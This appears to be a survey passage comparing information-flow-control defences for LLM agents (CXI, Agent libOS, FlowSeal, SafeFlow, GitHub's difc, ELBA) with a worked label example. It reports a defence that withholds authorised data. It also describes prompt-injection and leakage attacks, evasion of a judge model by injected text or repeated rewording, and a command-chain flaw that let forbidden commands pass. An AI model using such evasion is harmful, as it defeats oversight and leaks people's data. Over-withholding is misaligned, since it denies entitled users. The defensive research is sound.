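Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, considers a programming agent that reads a log of failed tests. The log names the faulty file, so the agent has to use some of its contents. But anyone who can write to the log could also insert a claim that a manager has approved a change, or name a tool for the agent to call. Checking the format of the tool call doesn't help, because an attacker's value can have the right format.

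Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) lets untrusted text supply a value only through a typed release, which permits one checked value in one field of a tool call:

1. The model finds a file path in the log and proposes it. The path still counts as untrusted.
2. Trusted code puts the path into a standard form, checks it against the project's files and creates a release of type `FilePath`.
3. The release names the field it is for. It can't supply the name of the tool, the approval or the target of a later command.
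4. Before the call runs, a gate checks that the value in every protected field comes from a trusted source or from a release made for that field.

Santos-Grueiro calls the second step declassification, but in the terms used here it is endorsement, because the value goes from untrusted to trusted. The agent can also quote a line of the log in a comment without a release, but if another agent later reads the comment, the line counts as untrusted again.

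The gate checks what influenced a choice as well as where the text came from. Even if a tool's name comes from a trusted list, the field counts as influenced by the log if the log led the model to choose that tool. Developers who run the model themselves can generate each protected field from a prompt that leaves out the untrusted text. With a commercial model, they can control only what they send it.

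A code change based on a bug report is harder to check than a file path, so CXI works out exactly what the change would do to the project's files, and trusted code must approve that effect. The call also needs a single-use permission, so untrusted text cannot make the agent repeat an action. The system ties these approvals to a single record of the action, and any later edit invalidates them.

In 400 runs on programming tasks, Santos-Grueiro found no unauthorised field, effect or call. The agent completed the task safely in 231 runs. In 73 runs the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 the effect lacked authorisation, and in 35 the action ran but did not solve the task. The result depends on the checking code, which Santos-Grueiro leaves outside the guarantee. If that code misses a hidden flaw in a change, CXI will still let the flawed change run, and will only ensure that no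 other change runs in its place.

### A release for one message

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which the host decides where data may go. The host is the software that runs the agents and the people who operate it. It keeps a register that lists each destination and the most sensitive data it may receive. The model can't declare an address trusted, and a message to several people has to pass the check for each of them.

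For some destinations, the register allows sensitive data only if a person approves the message. The approval then covers a single act of sending. The host ties it to:

- the agent's process and the operation
- the recipient and the current version of the register
- a digest of the payload, which changes if anyone alters the content
- the versions and labels of the source files
- the limits set for the task, and a deadline.

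Suppose Ana approves sending the summary to Chen. If the assistant then adds a sentence, the digest no longer matches and the approval is void. The assistant also can't use the approval to send the summary to Dee, or pass the approval to another agent. Ana's approval is much more precise than the credential marked "may send mail" in Zhou and Zhang's example.

Sending the email uses up the release. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the email was sent, the system treats the release as used and does not resend the email automatically. The source files keep their labels, so another email needs another approval. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate administrative permission, which the model cannot request through its memory tools. Approval to send sensitive data does not override the integrity check.

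In Zhang's main test, the agents completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. All 12 runs of a workflow test with a real model were also safe. The samples are small, and Zhang presents the results as describing one configuration. The results also don't show whether people approve the right messages.

### What a user's approval covers

Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant from an approval. A grant delegates part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or extends the grant. Text the agent reads can inform either decision but has no authority of its own. For example, the agent can look up Chen's address in a trusted directory, but the directory cannot entitle Chen to the summary.

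An approval can also go out of date while a message waits in a queue, because a contact may change or the user may withdraw consent. The system therefore has to check the approval again when it sends the message, as Agent libOS does.

An approval is useful only if the user understands the request. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives an example of the kind of request Claude Code makes, in which a single long command changes to another folder, edits a time limit in a settings file, runs a test script and saves the output. The user probably wants to tell the agent which folders it may change, but instead has to work out what the command does. The software can misread such commands too. A fault in March 2026 made Claude Code check only the first command in a chain against its list of forbidden commands, so the agent could put a forbidden command later in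 the chain.

Even a careful user may be unable to consent for everyone whose data is released. If Alex approves sending Priya's sales figures to Marco, the approval shows that Alex meant to send them, but not that Priya agreed.

### A second model as judge

A system can also ask a separate language model whether a message is safe to send. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes such a system, FlowSeal, and tests it with attacks that contain no injected commands. In one, an attacker gives the agent a page of true and false statements about someone's health and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements it leaves on the page reveal the person's diagnosis. In another, the attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. In a third, the attacker makes the request by email and has the agent put the data on a separate page.

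An existing defence instructs the agent to ask for the data subject's consent whenever someone requests information. It often fails because the agent does not recognise a task as a request for information.

FlowSeal's code intercepts every attempt by the agent to write or share data, so the agent does not decide when to check. If the recipient is not already approved and the agent has read protected records, the code sends those records and the proposed output to a separate model, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED. This model does not see the agent's conversation with an attacker.

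| Attack | Items leaked with consent instructions | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across all the attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the sensitive items. On harmless tasks, its agent succeeded 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best other defence. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7 per cent of the items under another defence and none under FlowSeal.

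Much of this depends on the second model's answers. When the researchers replaced every answer with SAFE, the leak rate in the shared-page attack rose from 0.5 to 24.9 per cent. When they replaced every answer with BLOCKED, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

FlowSeal also withholds data that it should release. In a test where the data subject was willing to consent, the agent passed on only 32.7 per cent of the authorised items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent under the other defences, mainly, it seems, because it asked for consent less often.

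The paper proves that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly answers SAFE. This leaves the difficult task of judging whether an output is safe to that model, whose error rates were measured on a fixed set of attacks that excluded prompt injection. Because the second model has to read the proposed output, an attacker who got the agent to copy a passage into that output could include instructions to the second model. The agent may also reword a blocked message and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts would be about 18 per cent.

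### Explanations that cannot authorise a release

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does not let a model's assessment authorise a release. It is for groups of agents that share a task. For example, one agent might read a file of credentials, a second rewrite the content and a third email it to an outsider. Each step may look reasonable to the agent that performs it.

SafeFlow carries labels from agent to agent and holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole chain. It releases an action only if the task requires it and the target is authorised. A model may point to evidence, but its explanations "cannot clear a taint", so an agent cannot get data out by arguing persuasively that sending it is harmless. Agent libOS has an optional classifier with a similar limit. It can ask for human review but cannot supply a missing permission.

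SafeFlow relies on models to assign some of the labels, divide up the task and reconstruct what happened. The release rules are deterministic, but they operate on the records these models produce. If a model fails to label credentials as sensitive, the rule about sensitive data does not apply to them.

On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent. When Dai and colleagues disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreak methods, the rate was between 19.1 and 32.3 per cent. The rule on explanations is sensible, but these results suggest it isn't enough when models also produce the facts the rules apply to.

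### Who can change an agent's tags at GitHub?

GitHub's MCP gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, has a package called `difc`. An early version of its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *difc* (2026), expands the name to "Decentralized Information Flow Control". Agents and data each have a set of secrecy tags, which restrict where data may go, and a set of integrity tags, which mark the agent or data as trusted.

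The later documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for packages in the programming language Go, lists three modes:

| Mode | If a read breaks the rules | If a write breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (the default) | the gateway blocks it | the gateway blocks it |
| Filter | the gateway removes the items the agent may not read | the gateway blocks it |
| Propagate | the gateway allows it and changes the agent's tags | the gateway blocks it |

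In propagate mode, an agent that reads a file gains the file's secrecy tags and loses any integrity tags that the file lacks, as in Biba's low-water mark. In the February 2026 documentation, the agent instead gained both kinds of tag. If the code worked as described, an agent could become more trusted by reading a trusted file, even after reading an attacker's page. The later version corrects this.

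The package lets the gateway's code register an agent with any tags, set default tags for new agents, add secrecy tags, and add or remove integrity tags. It has no dedicated function for removing an agent's secrecy tags, but code that holds the agent's labels can remove any tag with a general function. None of these functions requires proof that the tag's owner has agreed.

The right to change tags belongs to the gateway's code and to whoever writes and configures it. Unlike Flume, `difc` does not require a capability to remove a tag. Each tag is a piece of text, such as a project name. The package's `Capabilities` type is only a list of the tags that exist.

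A wildcard setting also lets a destination accept data with any secrecy tags. If two companies' projects shared the gateway, this one setting could release data from both. So the package, though called decentralised, gives owners no way to control their own tags.

### Programs with disjunction category labels

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, uses the disjunction category labels of Stefan and colleagues. An ELBA agent acts by writing a Haskell program, which the system type-checks before running. In Haskell, a program's type shows both what kind of result it gives and what effects it may have. If the developer asks the agent for a whole number, a program that also deletes files has the wrong type and never runs. The agent's programs can call other agents, which the same type also restricts.

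ELBA controls information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps a current label for each computation, raises it when the computation reads data and checks it before a write. An agent can have a subagent read untrusted messages in a separate computation and return a labelled reply. The main agent can then send the reply without reading it. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, as long as its label allows each call.

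Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long.

None of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against either system, even with the policies off, so these attacks did not test the labels. The researchers therefore forced any subagent that read an injected instruction to carry it out. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is better evidence for the labels than most AgentDojo results, because the models could not protect the system by ignoring the attack. But the policies reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent.

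ELBA's labels could require the consent of both Oak and Pine, and LIO supports privileges for relaxing labels. However, the tests only track where data came from and restrict agents that have read it. No owner in the case studies uses a privilege to release data. A developer who added such releases would have to decide whether programs written by the agent may use the privilege. The type check would not remove the need for this decision, because a program can have the right type and still use a permitted privilege to publish the wrong document.

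### Which of these systems are decentralised?

In a decentralised system, each owner can relax its own restrictions and nobody else's. By this standard, most of the systems are centralised:

| System | Who or what authorises a release | Can each owner relax only its own restrictions? |
|---|---|---|
| CXI | trusted code that applies one policy | no |
| Agent libOS | the host, with a person's approval for some messages | no |
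| FlowSeal | a second model, or the data owner | partly |
| SafeFlow | fixed rules | no |
| GitHub's `difc` | the gateway's code and settings | no |
| ELBA | code with the necessary privilege | possible, but not tested |

FlowSeal comes closest in practice to the decentralised label model. It records an owner for each protected record, and a summary of two records needs authorisation for both. But a second model can release a message without a request to either owner, and FlowSeal's formal model includes only one data subject.

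Central release decisions are harder to justify when agents from different organisations exchange data. Agent libOS keeps labels on messages between its own processes, so an agent can't remove a restriction by passing data to another agent. But another company's system might ignore the labels, and Zhang acknowledges that Agent libOS can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

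The model's provider may be another recipient, and sending it a record needs separate permission. GAAP, an environment for running agents, uses information-flow control to protect private data even from the model's provider, according to Zhou and colleagues. In a decentralised system, every owner whose data is in the prompt would have to either permit the provider to read that data or trust a platform to keep it from the provider.

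### Should the planner hold an owner's authority?

The simplest way to avoid blocked messages would be to give the planner the owners' authority, so that it could relax labels whenever a task required it. There is a short argument against this:

1. The planner reads untrusted text.
2. Untrusted text can influence the planner's choices.
3. A robust release must not depend on untrusted influence.

A planner with an owner's authority therefore cannot be relied on to make robust releases. Developers can try to avoid this conclusion by challenging any of the premises.

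Quarantine keeps untrusted text away from the planner. A planner like those in FIDES and CaMeL can often work without reading any outside text. But owners may disagree about which text is untrusted. If someone at Pine gives the agent a task, Pine trusts the request, while Oak may regard Pine as a possible attacker. Even a planner that reads only its users' requests then reads text that one owner distrusts, so quarantine works better for one owner than for several.

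Typed outputs limit what an attacker can tell the planner, which weakens the second premise. But if the question is whether Pine has agreed to publish the notes, an attacker needs only one false "yes". As with a fixed list of actions, the owner has to accept whatever each answer would release, which amounts to qualified robustness.

User approval lets an owner endorse a particular decision, so that the release no longer depends on the planner's judgement. The approval should cover the exact content and recipient, as in Agent libOS. An attacker may still influence which document the planner proposes, so the owner has to read the document. Each owner can approve the release of only its own data.

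The third premise is stronger than necessary. Chong and Myers's basic condition forbids influence only by people who would gain access through the release. If a web page's author cannot read the email to Ben, the page's influence on the email does not violate this condition. But relying on this condition is risky for an agent, because the author may be working with someone who can read the email.

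The argument against giving a planner general authority to relax labels is therefore convincing, especially when there are several owners. The planner can still propose releases. A short routine can hold the owner's authority and accept only inputs that the owner trusts or has endorsed.

### A client and an adviser

Suppose a client asks a financial adviser's agent which of five funds to buy. The client's records contain income, savings and free-text notes. The adviser has a private database of research on the funds. The client and the adviser both trust the company that runs the agent and the model, and both accept the model as a writer.

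In the simplest design, the agent puts everything into one context:

| Data | Confidentiality label | Who may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Client's request and records | {Client: Client, Adviser} | Client |
| Fund database | {Adviser: Adviser} | Adviser |
| Context, and anything the model writes from it | {Client: Client, Adviser; Adviser: Adviser} | Client, Adviser |

Only the adviser can read the model's recommendation, because the adviser's policy excludes the client. A program with the adviser's authority could add the client as a reader, but the release wouldn't be robust, because the client has influenced the recommendation and would gain access to it. For example, the client could write in the notes that the model should list the whole database.

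The adviser also can't solve the problem by endorsing the recommendation afterwards. The recommendation may depend on the database, which the client cannot read, and transparent endorsement forbids endorsing data that its possible writers could not read. The adviser has to endorse the client's information before the model sees it together with the database.

The adviser therefore writes a short routine that accepts a form with three answers: one of four age groups, one of three risk levels and one of four investment periods. The routine checks the form and endorses it as a request for one recommendation. Transparent endorsement allows this step because the client can read everything on the form. The model then receives the form and the database, but not the notes.

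A second routine accepts only the name of one of the five funds as the model's answer. The full sequence is:

| Step | Authority | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the form | Adviser | {Client: Client, Adviser}, untrusted by the adviser | {Client: Client, Adviser}, trusted by the adviser |
| Combine the form with the database | none needed | the two labels separately | {Client: Client, Adviser; Adviser: Adviser} |
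| Show the client the fund's name | Adviser | {Client: Client, Adviser; Adviser: Adviser} | {Client: Client, Adviser; Adviser: Client, Adviser} |
| Client lets an accountant see it | Client | {Client: Client, Adviser; Adviser: Client, Adviser} | {Client: Client, Adviser, Accountant; Adviser: Client, Adviser} |
| Adviser agrees | Adviser | {Client: Client, Adviser, Accountant; Adviser: Client, Adviser} | {Client: Client, Adviser, Accountant; Adviser: Client, Adviser, Accountant} |

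The accountant can read the recommendation only after the last step. In the third step, the adviser adds the client as a reader rather than removing its own policy, so it can still limit who else sees the recommendation. If the adviser had removed its policy, the client could have passed the recommendation to anyone.

The adviser can also work out how much the recommendations may reveal. The form has 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 possible combinations, and a choice among five funds carries at most 2.3 bits. If each combination always gets the same answer, a client who tries them all learns at most about 111 bits about the database. A model may answer differently each time, so the adviser could generate the 48 answers in advance, review them and use them for every client.

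If the client asks for an explanation, the adviser can't use the same routine, because free text could quote the database. The explanation keeps the adviser's policy until someone with the adviser's authority has read and approved that exact text.

An agent using reader sets would calculate {Client, Adviser} ⊔ {Adviser} = {Adviser} and also block the explanation at first. But if it then asked its user, the client, for approval, the client could release the adviser's research with one click.
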